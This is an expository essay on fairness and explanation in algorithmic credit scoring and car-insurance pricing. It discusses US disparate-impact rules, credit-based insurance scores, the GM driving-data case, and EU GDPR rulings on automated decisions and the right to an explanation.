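Reasons can also help people detect discrimination. Suppose that most night-shift workers in a city belong to one ethnic minority, and a lender there deducts points for night-time purchases. The rule applies to everyone but would disadvantage that minority most. Lawyers call this disparate impact, as distinct from disparate treatment, which means deliberately treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race.

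For almost fifty years Regulation B recognised an "effects test" for disparate impact. A practice with a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group could be illegal even if the lender meant no harm. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless a less harmful practice would have met that need about as well. Under this test, the lender could have defended the night-time rule by pointing to its lower losses. The applicant could have replied that bank-account data predicts default equally well and excludes fewer people from the minority. The old test did not forbid strange factors, but it gave lenders a reason to check whom they were excluding.

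CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the effects test, effective 21 July 2026. The bureau argues that the act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and it reads that phrase as referring to a lender's reasons. It says the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under other laws because their text refers to the consequences of an action. It also fears that lenders worried about disparate impact will start taking race into account when they design policies, or avoid innovations whose effects they cannot predict. Opponents reply that Congress wrote the 1976 law with the effects test in mind, and a Senate report from that year supports them. The bureau acknowledges the report but gives more weight to the act's wording. Many opponents also told the bureau that the test matters more now that lenders use artificial intelligence.

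Under the new commentary, a neutral factor is illegal only if it stands in for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis. The intent requirement does not suit fitted models well. A lender may have run a fitting procedure on thousands of variables, and the procedure may have selected night-time purchases only because they predicted default. The minority would suffer the same harm without anyone having intended it.

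NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* points out that borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and other home-related loans. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, whether they can bring such claims depends largely on the state. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists New York and Illinois among the states whose laws courts and enforcement agencies have read as allowing them. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the federal rule appeared. Borrowers can also sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself and argue that the bureau has misread it, since courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation.

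The rule may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to overturn it, and in October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second suit. Rouzer (2026) announced the second suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* on behalf of the NCLC, one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs. Law360 also reported it in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

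Berg and colleagues found that their ten signs had little connection with customers' age, sex or postcode, which is somewhat reassuring. But they did not examine race or ethnicity, and the pattern may not hold in a country where night work, cheap phones and poverty are distributed differently.

### A notice that lists "purchases made at night"

Suppose that an American lender scores applicants on four factors and requires 125 points. The figures are invented.

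| Factor | Applicant's points | Average applicant's points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of purchases | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Email provider | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Type of device | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Payment record | 60 | 55 | none |
| Total | 105 | 150 | |

Under the CFPB commentary, a lender can, for example, choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average. Her notice would then list purchases made at night, her email provider and her device, in that order. The lender could instead compare her with people who only just passed, which might change the order. In a more complex model, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so there may be no separate score for each factor to compare.

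She learns from this notice that her payment record was not the problem. Without the notice, she might have spent months paying off a card that was not hurting her application. But she does not learn why shopping at night counts against her, and the lender may not know either. The rule is still nonintuitive, in Selbst and Barocas's sense, after the lender has disclosed it. The commentary might even allow the lender to write "time of purchases" and leave her to guess which hours lower her score.

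The notice gives her a chance to correct the record if the lender has made a mistake about the purchases, such as logging them in the wrong time zone or attributing her teenage son's purchases to her. If the record is accurate, she could still write back to explain that she works nights and has never missed a payment, but the notice rule does not entitle her to a second decision.

She could also start shopping at lunchtime. She would reach 130 and pass with average points for the time of her purchases, but she would be no more likely to repay than before. The lender does not have to tell her that she would pass, because Regulation B requires it to give reasons but not the points or the pass mark. She might change her habits for a year and find that it was not enough, or that the lender had replaced the model.

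### Explanation as a means of speaking up for oneself

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends giving reasons by arguing that people have an interest in informed self-advocacy. This means being able to represent their interests and values to those who make decisions about them, and to pursue those interests within the institutions they live under. They need to understand an institution's rules to plan ahead, and to know what went wrong to hold someone responsible. Her argument concerns hierarchical institutions that people cannot easily avoid, so it is stronger for mortgages and car loans than for a furniture shop that also accepts payment in advance.

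Vredenburgh thinks people are owed both a causal explanation of how the rules produced their result and a normative explanation of what is supposed to justify those rules. An adverse action notice gives part of the causal explanation and none of the normative one, so the American rule falls short of her standard for every applicant. The missing justification matters little to someone with missed payments, who can supply it herself, but a great deal to the night-time shopper, who can't.

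A lender could honestly reply that it uses the factor because it predicts default. That answer would be more useful than silence if it included the numbers. If an applicant knew that 2% of night-time customers default, compared with 1% of customers overall, she could argue that the difference is too small to matter, or that it should not apply to people who work nights. But the explanation would help her make her case only if the lender had a procedure for hearing it and someone with the authority to consider it.

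### Explanation as a route to a different result

In *The Philosophical Basis of Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano focus on recourse, a person's ability to get an unfavourable decision reversed. They regard it as a robust good, meaning that part of its value lies in being able to count on it in situations that may never arise. A borrower who gets her loan still benefits from knowing that she could recover from a later refusal. They argue that recourse supports two things people need for a good life: the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, such as buying a house or starting a business, and trust in the institutions that can upset those plans.

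This sets a higher standard than disclosure, because a list of true reasons may contain nothing that the applicant can act on. They also stress the position of the worst off, who may be unable to make a change that looks easy. A night-shift cleaner may be unable to buy a newer phone or shop in the lunch hour, as a well-paid office worker can, although the notice would give them both the same advice.

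Recourse and self-advocacy can also be reasons to use different factors. Someone who cares only about recourse might prefer the hour of purchase to the payment record, since most people can change their shopping hours within a week and repairing a payment record takes years. Self-advocacy is a reason to use the payment record, because an applicant can understand why it matters and dispute a mistake in it. Recourse seems more valuable when the change also makes the applicant more likely to repay, since otherwise she has to change her behaviour without reducing the lender's risk.

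### The objection that people will game the factors

Lenders have a serious objection to telling people more. Once applicants know that night-time purchases count against them, those likely to default can shop by day as easily as anyone else, and the factor will stop predicting default. The lender would then make more bad loans or charge everyone more. It might also go back to the bureau score, which would hurt the people the new data had helped.

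Berg and colleagues argue that if imitating a good customer takes no money or effort, everyone will do it and the sign will become uninformative. If it takes enough of either, only some people will bother, and the sign may become even more informative than before. They found that most of the predictive power came from signs that cost money to change, such as the device, or that a customer would have to think about with every purchase, such as the hour of purchase. They also fitted the model to purchases from the first five months and tested it on purchases from the last five, and it was about as accurate as before. But this is weak evidence about what would happen if lenders disclosed the signs, because people who do not know that a sign matters have no reason to change it.

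The objection that people will game the factors they know about applies to some factors more than others. People who learn that missed payments count against them and start paying on time are doing what the lender wants. If a factor stops working once people know about it, it was useful only because they didn't know, and an applicant could reasonably resent that. But factors that still work after disclosure are not always fairer. An expensive phone is hard to fake because poor people cannot afford one. Berg and colleagues compare it to the good suit that people once wore to visit the bank.

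American law already accepts some gaming of loan scores, because every refused applicant is entitled to the principal reasons and can post them online. Keeping the reasons secret until an applicant is refused therefore favours people who have been refused before or who know where to look, while everyone else has to be refused to learn them.

### Telling people before they act

This is one argument for publishing the factors in advance. Another follows from Vredenburgh's point about planning, since a person cannot have planned around a rule that she learned of only after it had counted against her. Advance notice would also answer part of the original complaint, because someone who shopped at night knowing that lenders might hold it against her could not say this was unforeseeable.

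But a warning on the application form would come too late, because the applicant would already have made the purchases and could only withdraw. A useful warning would have to reach her months or years earlier, from lenders she had never heard of, each with its own list of signs. Berg and colleagues worry about a world in which people constantly consider the traces they leave online. People can manage a conventional credit score mostly by being careful with money, but to manage these signs they would have to think about the time of day, their spelling and their brand of phone in everyday life.

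Advance notice is therefore most useful for factors that people already expect to count, and that would make them better borrowers if they improved them. Notice that the hour of a purchase counts would mainly help people who can choose when they shop. Knowing the rule before she applied would do little to help the night-shift cleaner, who is asleep at noon.

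## Credit scores in car insurance: is accurate prediction enough?

In most American states, a driver who has missed credit card payments pays more for car insurance than one who has not, even if neither has ever had an accident. Missed payments help to predict how much a driver will cost, though it is much harder to see why they should matter to a car insurer than to a lender. American insurance law has traditionally treated this predictive value as a good enough reason to charge the driver more. Regulators and legislators have argued about this since the 1990s, and their arguments show what people object to even when they accept that a prediction works.

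### How credit records came to affect premiums

The sociologist Barbara Kiviat traces the history of insurers' use of credit records in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019). Some insurers looked at credit files in the nineteenth century, and Congress confirmed in 1970 that they could. In the early 1990s Fair Isaac (now FICO) developed a score that used credit records to predict insurance claims instead of loan defaults. Regulators found out about these scores partly from drivers whose premiums had suddenly risen, sometimes to double or more.

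*Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2026), from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, cites FICO's estimate that about 95% of car insurers use these scores where the law allows it. Drivers with poor credit pay 69% more on average than drivers with good credit, according to a NerdWallet analysis reported by the news site Briefs.

Most regulators eventually accepted that the scores worked after seeing statistical studies, but they were slow to do so because the companies treated their models as trade secrets. In 2004, for example, the Texas Department of Insurance reported that drivers with the worst scores cost insurers about twice as much per car as drivers with the best.

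### Actuarial fairness

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 in 100 drivers with good scores and 8 in 100 with poor scores make a claim each year, and that every claim costs $5,000. The insurer can expect to pay out $250 a year for each driver with a good score and $400 for each driver with a poor one. According to the principle of actuarial fairness, people should pay in line with their expected cost, so the insurer should charge drivers with poor scores $150 more. Otherwise, drivers with good scores would subsidise them. The principle applies regardless of why the two groups differ, and even though 92 in 100 drivers with poor scores will pay the extra money and claim nothing that year.

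Most states wrote this principle into law in the early twentieth century. Their statutes forbid "unfair discrimination", which they define as price differences that do not reflect differences in expected losses and expenses. On this view, any fact that predicts an insurer's costs is fair to use.

Some insurers have also tried to predict which customers will put up with a higher price, a practice known as price optimisation. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Urges States to Follow Texas's Lead and Ban Price Optimization* objects that this makes loyal customers pay more whatever their risk. Actuarial fairness supports that objection. But actuarial fairness conflicts with an older idea of insurance, whose purpose is for lucky people to help pay for unlucky ones.

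### Carelessness or lack of money

Insurers have often said that they do not need to explain why credit scores correlate with claims. At a congressional hearing in 2003, a lawyer for Allstate said that the company relied on the score's ability to predict, not on any explanation for it. In Florida in 2009, the actuary Michael Miller argued that nobody can establish why any rating factor works, since past accidents do not cause future ones either.

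The industry nevertheless offered the explanation that some people are careless about everything. An insurance executive told a Michigan hearing in 2002 that people who do not repay their debts are probably the same people who drive through red lights.

Jay Bradford, the insurance commissioner of Arkansas, suggested a different explanation. A driver who can afford a $600 repair will often pay for it herself to keep her premium down, while a driver on the minimum wage has to claim. The poorer driver is also more likely to have chosen a low deductible, the amount she must pay before the insurer contributes. Lack of money would explain both her poor credit and her claims, and she might be no more likely to crash than anyone else. When a congressman asked in 2010 whether the scores predicted accidents and not only claims, one witness said he had seen no study showing that they did.

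An insurer following actuarial fairness would charge the same price under either explanation. Policymakers thought the difference mattered a great deal, because many of them were willing to let insurers charge people more for being irresponsible but not for being poor. Neither side proved its explanation. Selbst and Barocas warn that people easily invent plausible stories for a correlation, and their warning applies to both sides.

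### How policymakers judged the scores

Kiviat studied more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from hearings, official investigations and lawmaking since the early 1990s. Insurance was a hard test for critics of prediction because the law and the profession already accepted predictive data as fair. She found that policymakers still asked why credit scores predicted claims and why people had low scores, and used the answers to decide whether a driver deserved to pay more.

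Policymakers objected most when blameless or sensible behaviour lowered a person's score. Some models lowered the score if a lender had failed to report how much the person owed, and Georgia's insurance commissioner asked how that could count against the borrower. A Michigan legislator complained that his grandparents would pay more because they had always paid cash and never borrowed. Applying to several lenders for a mortgage could also lower a score, although policymakers thought comparing offers was prudent.

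They responded by making insurers separate people whom the score had lumped together, which Kiviat calls de-commensuration. A model law, which 29 states adopted in whole or in part, required insurers to make exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances". These included serious illness, the death of a spouse, child or parent, divorce, identity theft, involuntary unemployment lasting three months or more, and military deployment overseas. Many states also required insurers to count several mortgage applications made close together as one.

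These exceptions did much less for people whose low scores had no single cause. Drivers could not document the effect of decades of segregation on their scores the way they could document a divorce. A 2007 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report found that more than a quarter of African Americans in its sample had scores in the lowest tenth, and only 3% in the highest. The industry replied that the scores predicted claims within every racial group. Critics replied that if exclusion from ordinary credit had lowered those scores, higher premiums would make people pay for the discrimination they had suffered.

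Outright bans were rare, partly because they would raise premiums for people with good scores. When polls suggested that Oregon voters would approve a ban in 2006, insurers spent $5 million on messages defending the scores and reversed public opinion. Kiviat relied mostly on public statements, so her study is better evidence of which arguments policymakers thought respectable than of their motives.

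### What 1,095 Americans thought was fair

Politicians may not share the public's views. Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, surveyed 1,095 adults chosen to represent the US population. Each rated 16 types of data that a car insurer might use to set prices or refuse cover, and 16 that a lender might use to set interest rates or refuse loans. Kiviat told them that the company had found every type to be predictive.

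| Type of data | Fair for a car insurer to use | Fair for a lender to use |
|---|---|---|
| Accident history | about 75% | not asked |
| Speeding tickets | 75% | 33% |
| Hard braking, acceleration and sharp turns | 50% | not asked |
| Credit report or score | 36% | 68% |
| When or where a person drives | about 30% | not asked |
| Record of paying rent on time | not asked | about 75% |

Support for using credit records was almost twice as high for lenders as for insurers, and the reverse was true of speeding tickets. Social media activity, web browsing and grocery purchases had some of the lowest support for both, along with race and sex. People did not think information was fair to use just because it recorded a choice.

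Kiviat also asked respondents to explain some of their ratings. Those who thought a type of data was fair usually said that it was related to the outcome. A few mentioned the statistics, but far more gave their own explanation of the connection, for example that someone who pays one bill late will pay others late. Those who thought a type was unfair sometimes said that it was unrelated to the outcome. More often, they complained that it grouped people who had behaved well with people who had behaved badly. One respondent wrote about driving late at night, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer."

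### Unforeseeable, unrelated or undeserved

Respondents knew from the survey which data the company would use, so surprise cannot explain why they rejected so much of it. Drivers can easily guess that an insurer might count night-time driving against them, and many respondents did, but only about 30% thought its use was fair. About three-quarters accepted a lender's use of rent payments, though many tenants would not expect a lender to see them. Foreseeability therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for people to think a factor fair.

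It is less clear whether people object more to unrelated data or to undeserved results. Kiviat asked for explanations only about past addresses, credit scores, two types of driving data and three types of bill. For these, people complained more often that the result was undeserved than that the data was unrelated. But nobody had to explain why using grocery purchases or web browsing would be unfair, and the lack of an obvious connection may matter more there. The EU's ban on social scoring reflects a similar concern by restricting the use of data from unrelated settings.

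The survey also provides little evidence of how people feel when they discover afterwards what a company has done. Respondents read about a plan, with no mention of whether anyone had agreed to it. Some wrote that any of the data would be fair to use with consent, which suggests that people can object to being surprised as well as to the choice of data.

### Treating drivers as individuals

One respondent had moved often when young but had never failed to repay a loan, and thought it grossly unfair for a lender to count the moves. People often make this complaint by saying that a company should treat them as individuals rather than as members of a group.

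In *We Are All Different* (2011), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that this is what makes using statistics wrong. Even a driver's own accident record matters only because other drivers with similar records have tended to have more accidents. If treating someone as an individual means avoiding generalisations, no insurer could ever do it. He suggests it could instead mean using all relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. An insurer would fail this test if it relied on a credit score and ignored twenty years of safe driving. It would do better by using both, and might do better still by also recording every journey.

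People who want insurers to know less about them will dislike this result. A defender could reply that information is not reasonably available if an insurer has to intrude on someone to get it. That reply is sensible, but it relies on a view about privacy that does not follow from the demand to be treated as an individual.

Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) connects treating a person as an individual with respecting her autonomy. He thinks this means giving reasonable weight to available, relevant evidence of how she has shaped her life through her choices. Anyone who predicts her choices must also not disparage her ability to make them for herself. This account explains the appeal of the exceptions for life events better than Lippert-Rasmussen's does. A driver who shows that cancer treatment caused her debts has given the insurer evidence that they do not reflect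 how she chose to live.

Insurers could answer that a premium reflects only the average cost of a group and is not a judgement of anyone's character. But that answer is less convincing because the industry has defended the scores by saying that people who neglect their debts also drive through red lights. On Eidelson's account, not all group pricing is wrong. Charging a driver more because hail is common where she lives need not disrespect her, since her choices have little to do with the likely damage to her parked car.

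Kiviat's respondents mostly had a narrower complaint than either philosopher discusses. They accepted that insurers would group drivers by accident history, but objected to insurers grouping a night nurse with someone driving home from a bar just because both drive late at night.

### Paying for what one cannot control

Another argument is that nobody should pay more because of something she could not have avoided. It follows from luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. On this view, a driver whose credit score fell because of a recession should not also pay more for insurance.

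Insurers reply that if she does not pay the extra cost, other drivers will, and they did not cause the recession either. A luck egalitarian can accept this, because on that view neither good nor bad luck should affect what people pay. But this supports spreading the cost over everyone, which goes much further than most policymakers wanted. Kiviat points out that they excused people for bad luck without asking whether people with high scores had earned their low premiums.

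Whether people can control their credit scores also poorly explains the exceptions that states made. People choose to divorce or join the army, and the Michigan grandparents chose not to borrow. Policymakers protected them because they considered those choices acceptable, so their standard was closer to what people deserve than to what they can control. During the financial crisis, banks cut credit limits, and scores fell as a result. Fair Isaac argued that customers could still control their balances. That was partly true, but someone who has to pay down a debt because her bank changed its policy has done nothing to deserve a higher premium.

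A standard based on what customers deserve also has problems. An insurer would have to find out why each customer fell into debt and decide which reasons were good enough. Customers would have to disclose illnesses and family problems to get an ordinary price. Opinions about what people deserve also change, and Kiviat notes that not long ago many people would have blamed someone for getting divorced.

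Spreading the cost avoids these enquiries, but it can weaken the incentive to be careful. Preserving that incentive is a good reason to charge more for speeding but a weak one to charge more for poor credit, because paying off a card does not make anyone a safer driver. A single insurer that ignored the scores might lose the customers who cost least to insure, but a ban covering every insurer would largely prevent that. Loi and Christen (2021) point out that mistakes in pricing insurance have different consequences from mistakes in medical diagnosis or sentencing. An excessive premium is less serious than a wrongful prison term, but drivers cannot simply decline to buy insurance, because nearly every state requires it.

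### State law in 2026

California, Hawaii and Massachusetts ban credit scores in car insurance, according to Briefs. The NAIC says that insurers in most states may use a score but cannot raise a premium or refuse cover because of it alone. Many states also require insurers to tell customers when credit information has counted against them, much as lenders must give reasons for refusing a loan. Insurance Business' *Texas mandates credit‑based re‑rating for personal lines insurers* explains that Texas customers with policies issued or renewed since January 2026 can also ask once a year for a new price based on a current credit report. This gives customers a form of recourse if their credit has recovered.

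Legislators in several other states proposed bans in 2026. Missouri's *HB 2632*, for example, would stop car insurers from using any information from credit bureaus to set rates. Illinois passed a weaker law in August. According to Capitol News Illinois, it bans "unfairly discriminatory" rates but doesn't specifically prohibit credit scores, so the dispute over what counts as unfair will probably continue.

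Other recent proposals are also about what people deserve. *New Jersey bill shields bereaved families from auto insurance rate penalties* (Santiago, 2026) describes a plan to protect families whose cover lapsed because the policyholder died. *Missouri targets not-at-fault surcharges in auto rate overhaul* (Romero, 2026) reports that Missouri's regulators want to ban surcharges on drivers who were not at fault in an accident. The same package would require insurers to justify every rate actuarially by 2028, so Missouri would demand accurate predictions while forbidding insurers to act on some of them.

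Colorado regulates insurers' use of outside data without banning it. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) covers credit scores, social media habits, purchases, court records and data from devices in cars. Since July 2026, car insurers there have had to show on request how they check whether such data leads to unfair racial discrimination and how they correct any they find. They must also ensure that the data is "credible, relevant, and appropriate" for its purpose. The regulation does not define "relevant", so an insurer could argue that a correlation with claims is enough. Its provision on complaints is more demanding, because insurers must give people the information they need to take meaningful action after an adverse decision.

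### Driving data that drivers did not know they were sharing

Data on how people drive avoids most of the objections to credit scores, because it is plainly related to accidents and drivers can usually avoid a surcharge by driving more carefully. Kiviat found that regulators had barely questioned the use of driving data, though some worried about people who work at night. Yet this data has led to some of the largest recent legal cases about insurance data.

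Between 2016 and 2024, General Motors (GM) enrolled millions of drivers in Smart Driver, a programme that tracked their driving. GM said the programme would help them drive more safely and promised not to share their data with insurers without permission. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026) reports that investigators found GM sold the data anyway to brokers who supplied insurers, and that some drivers paid higher premiums as a result. In October 2026 GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle the case brought by 36 attorneys general. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports that nearly 10.3 million drivers were affected.

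The California Attorney General, who reached a separate settlement in May, said that GM had reportedly earned only about $20 million from selling the data to two brokers. Carrier Management (2026) reported that California drivers probably avoided higher premiums because state law bars insurers from using such data to set rates.

In January 2026 the FTC finalised an order that bans GM for five years from giving driving and location data to consumer reporting agencies. For twenty years, GM must also get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as helping emergency services find a driver.

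Allstate faces a class action over tracking software in other companies' phone apps. The plaintiffs allege that the software recorded braking and speed even when the phone's owner was a passenger, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Allstate can’t delete class action over alleged secret app tracking*. If so, an insurer could charge someone more because of how her taxi driver brakes. In March 2026, a federal judge dismissed some of the claims (Bloomberg Law, *Allstate Narrows Privacy Case Over Driver Data Collection*, 2026) but allowed the case to continue.

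A GM customer who often braked hard could hardly deny that this was related to her risk of an accident, and she might even have deserved a higher premium. Her complaint was that she had joined a programme to improve her driving and had no reason to expect it to affect her insurance premium.

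## A phone contract refused in Austria: what European law lets people learn and challenge

American law has separate rules for lenders, insurers and other businesses that draw inferences about people. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly all such businesses, and it entitles people to ask a company what data it holds about them. A dispute in Vienna over a €10-a-month phone contract settled much of what a company must explain when it has used such data to turn someone down.

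### What the customer asked for

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, describes the case of a customer it calls CK. A mobile operator refused to give CK a new contract or extend her old one because an automated assessment by a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had found that she was not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her what the GDPR calls "meaningful information about the logic involved".

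The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK anything more. It particularly wanted to protect its method of calculation and the exact sources of its data, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. It had told CK her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that this information was not enough. But the city council of Vienna rejected CK's application to enforce the ruling, saying that the agency had done its duty, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling.

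CK challenged the council's decision, and the Vienna court that heard her case appointed an expert. The expert thought the agency should give her the data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex, as well as its formula and the value it had assigned her for each factor. The expert also thought the agency should list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. That would have meant disclosing data about other people.

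The score the agency sent CK showed very good credit, but the operator had rejected her as too risky for a phone contract of €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's information was untrue and asked the CJEU how much the agency had to disclose.

### Articles 15 and 22, and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person get a copy of the data a company holds about her. If the company has made certain automated decisions about her, she can also ask for meaningful information about their logic and consequences.

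Article 22 defines those decisions as ones that a company makes solely by automated processing and that have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A person has the right not to be subject to such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her put her case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The American rule on credit refusals entitles applicants to reasons but does not give them these other rights.

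Credit agencies could try to avoid Article 22 by saying that they only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The bank would not know how the agency had calculated the number, so a customer might get an explanation from neither. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating the probability that someone will pay is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the result when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with that person. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first interpretation of Article 22.

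The CJEU called such credit scoring "prohibited in principle", so an agency can do it only under one of the exceptions, even if nobody complains. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to decide whether the score had determined the refusal of credit and whether an exception applied. CK's case had been on hold while the CJEU considered SCHUFA's. The SCHUFA ruling helped her because the agency knew how it had scored her and the phone company probably did not.

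### What counts as an explanation

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision was made and of its result. CK could require the agency to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. The court reasoned that people who do not understand why they were turned down cannot properly use their right to contest the decision.

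The agency could not satisfy this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, since CK would have understood neither. It also could not excuse itself by saying that its system was too complicated to explain. The explanation had to let her tell which of her data the agency had used. If the agency had sent her a favourable score but given the operator a different one, she could ask to see the operator's score and have the difference explained.

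The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. That would be more useful than an American notice that gives "length of residence" as a reason, because she would know how much longer she had to stay. But such an explanation may give her nothing to act on, as when the agency tells her she would have passed at the age of forty. When a score has dozens of inputs, many different changes could also have altered the result, and the court did not specify which of them the agency should mention. The rule could also still be nonintuitive, in Selbst and Barocas's sense, after the agency had explained it.

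### Who decides what is a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would endanger a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if an explanation would reveal data about other customers, as the expert's list of scores would have done.

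This arrangement also protects companies. A court may decide that CK should see only part of the material, and she would then have to trust the court that the rest was in order. She would still be better off than before, when the agency could describe its scoring in two words and nobody outside the agency could tell whether the description was true.

### Data that reveal something sensitive indirectly

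Both articles apply to data of any kind. The GDPR is stricter about special category data, such as data about health, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation or political opinions. Article 9 forbids companies from processing such data unless one of ten exceptions applies. Article 22 allows only two of these exceptions for automated decisions: explicit consent and substantial public interest.

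A Lithuanian case tested whether these rules cover what can be inferred about people as well as what they state outright. Lithuania required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including those of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", and published the declarations online. The applicant had failed to file a declaration and challenged the penalty, according to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*. A partner's name can show that someone is gay, even if the declaration does not mention sexual orientation.

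In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the CJEU held that publishing such details counts as processing special category data. The test, quoted in Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, is whether data are "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information". According to the law firm Wiggin, the court thought a narrower reading would treat some kinds of sensitive data differently from others, which did not fit the GDPR as a whole.

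Any reader can work out a man's sexual orientation from his husband's name. The Facebook likes that Kosinski and his colleagues studied suggest it only when combined, and often wrongly. It is unclear how probable an inference must be before the data behind it are "liable" to reveal anything. If a slight probability were enough, the rule would cover nearly all data. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* raises this difficulty.

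Under a more workable reading, whether the rule applies would also depend on what the company is trying to find out. A shop that keeps receipts for prenatal vitamins might then fall outside the rule, but one that scores its customers on how likely they are to be pregnant is plainly processing data about their health. On this reading, a European lender that gave people lower scores because their purchases suggested illness would need their explicit consent or a law permitting it, even if it never recorded a diagnosis.

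### Proposals to change the rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other laws. It was still a proposal in December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states' governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February. Negotiations on a final text cannot start before then. The outcome is hard to predict because members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, which the privacy group noyb analyses in *Ranking*.

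The Commission wants to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. AK Europa's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), from the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that this would abandon the general prohibition. The Commission would also let a company argue that automation was necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a trade union institute's study of what the Commission's wording could change. Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. A court sided with three of them because Uber had not shown that its human reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Under that wording, Uber could argue that it needed no human reviewers.

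EU governments have been more cautious. A Council of the EU draft of the *Digital Omnibus*, dated 21 May 2026, restored the wording of a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its preamble still appeared to accept that a company may automate a decision that a human could have made.

The Commission also wants to let companies refuse access requests from people who use them for purposes other than protecting their data. Turki gives the example of a worker gathering evidence for an employment dispute. A credit agency might object to CK's request on the same ground, since CK presumably cared more about getting a phone than about data protection. The May draft is narrower and requires evidence of abusive intent, for example that someone made a request hoping to be refused so that she could demand compensation.

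Another change would make an exception for AI developers whose training data or models incidentally contain sensitive data. They would have to try to keep such data out and erase any they found. If erasing it was impossible or took disproportionate effort, they would have to stop the model from using it in its answers. The May draft adds that the exception does not cover sensitive data from people's prompts. The October position also allows some use of sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

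### What falls outside these rights

CK knew to ask about her score because the operator had refused her and told her why. If it had offered her a more expensive tariff without saying why, she might never have found out. The GDPR requires companies to tell people about automated decision-making and its logic when they collect the data, but a notice written for every customer is unlikely to tell one of them what will count against her. Getting an answer can also take a long time. More than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, and the Vienna court still had to apply that judgment.

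The right to contest a decision is also weaker when the decision rests on a prediction that nobody can check yet, as in CK's case. Articles 15 and 22 give little guidance on whether an agency should judge her by her address at all. That is a matter for rules on which inferences companies may use.

Article 22 also applies only to decisions with serious effects. The CJEU was evidently willing to apply it to a €10 phone contract, so the threshold is not very high, but most of what a chatbot does with a guess about its user would probably fall below it. Suppose an assistant infers from a woman's questions that she has little money, and suggests cheaper products. It may have guessed wrong and served her badly, but it has not refused her anything. The table shows how the present rules would probably apply to this and similar cases.

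| What the chatbot does | Can she see the guess? | Can she demand an explanation and human review? | Do the rules on sensitive data apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests cheaper products and records nothing | There may be nothing to see | No | No |
| Stores a note that she is probably a nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Stores a note that she is probably depressed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refuses her a loan automatically for a bank | Yes, if the bank keeps it | Yes | Only if it uses sensitive data |

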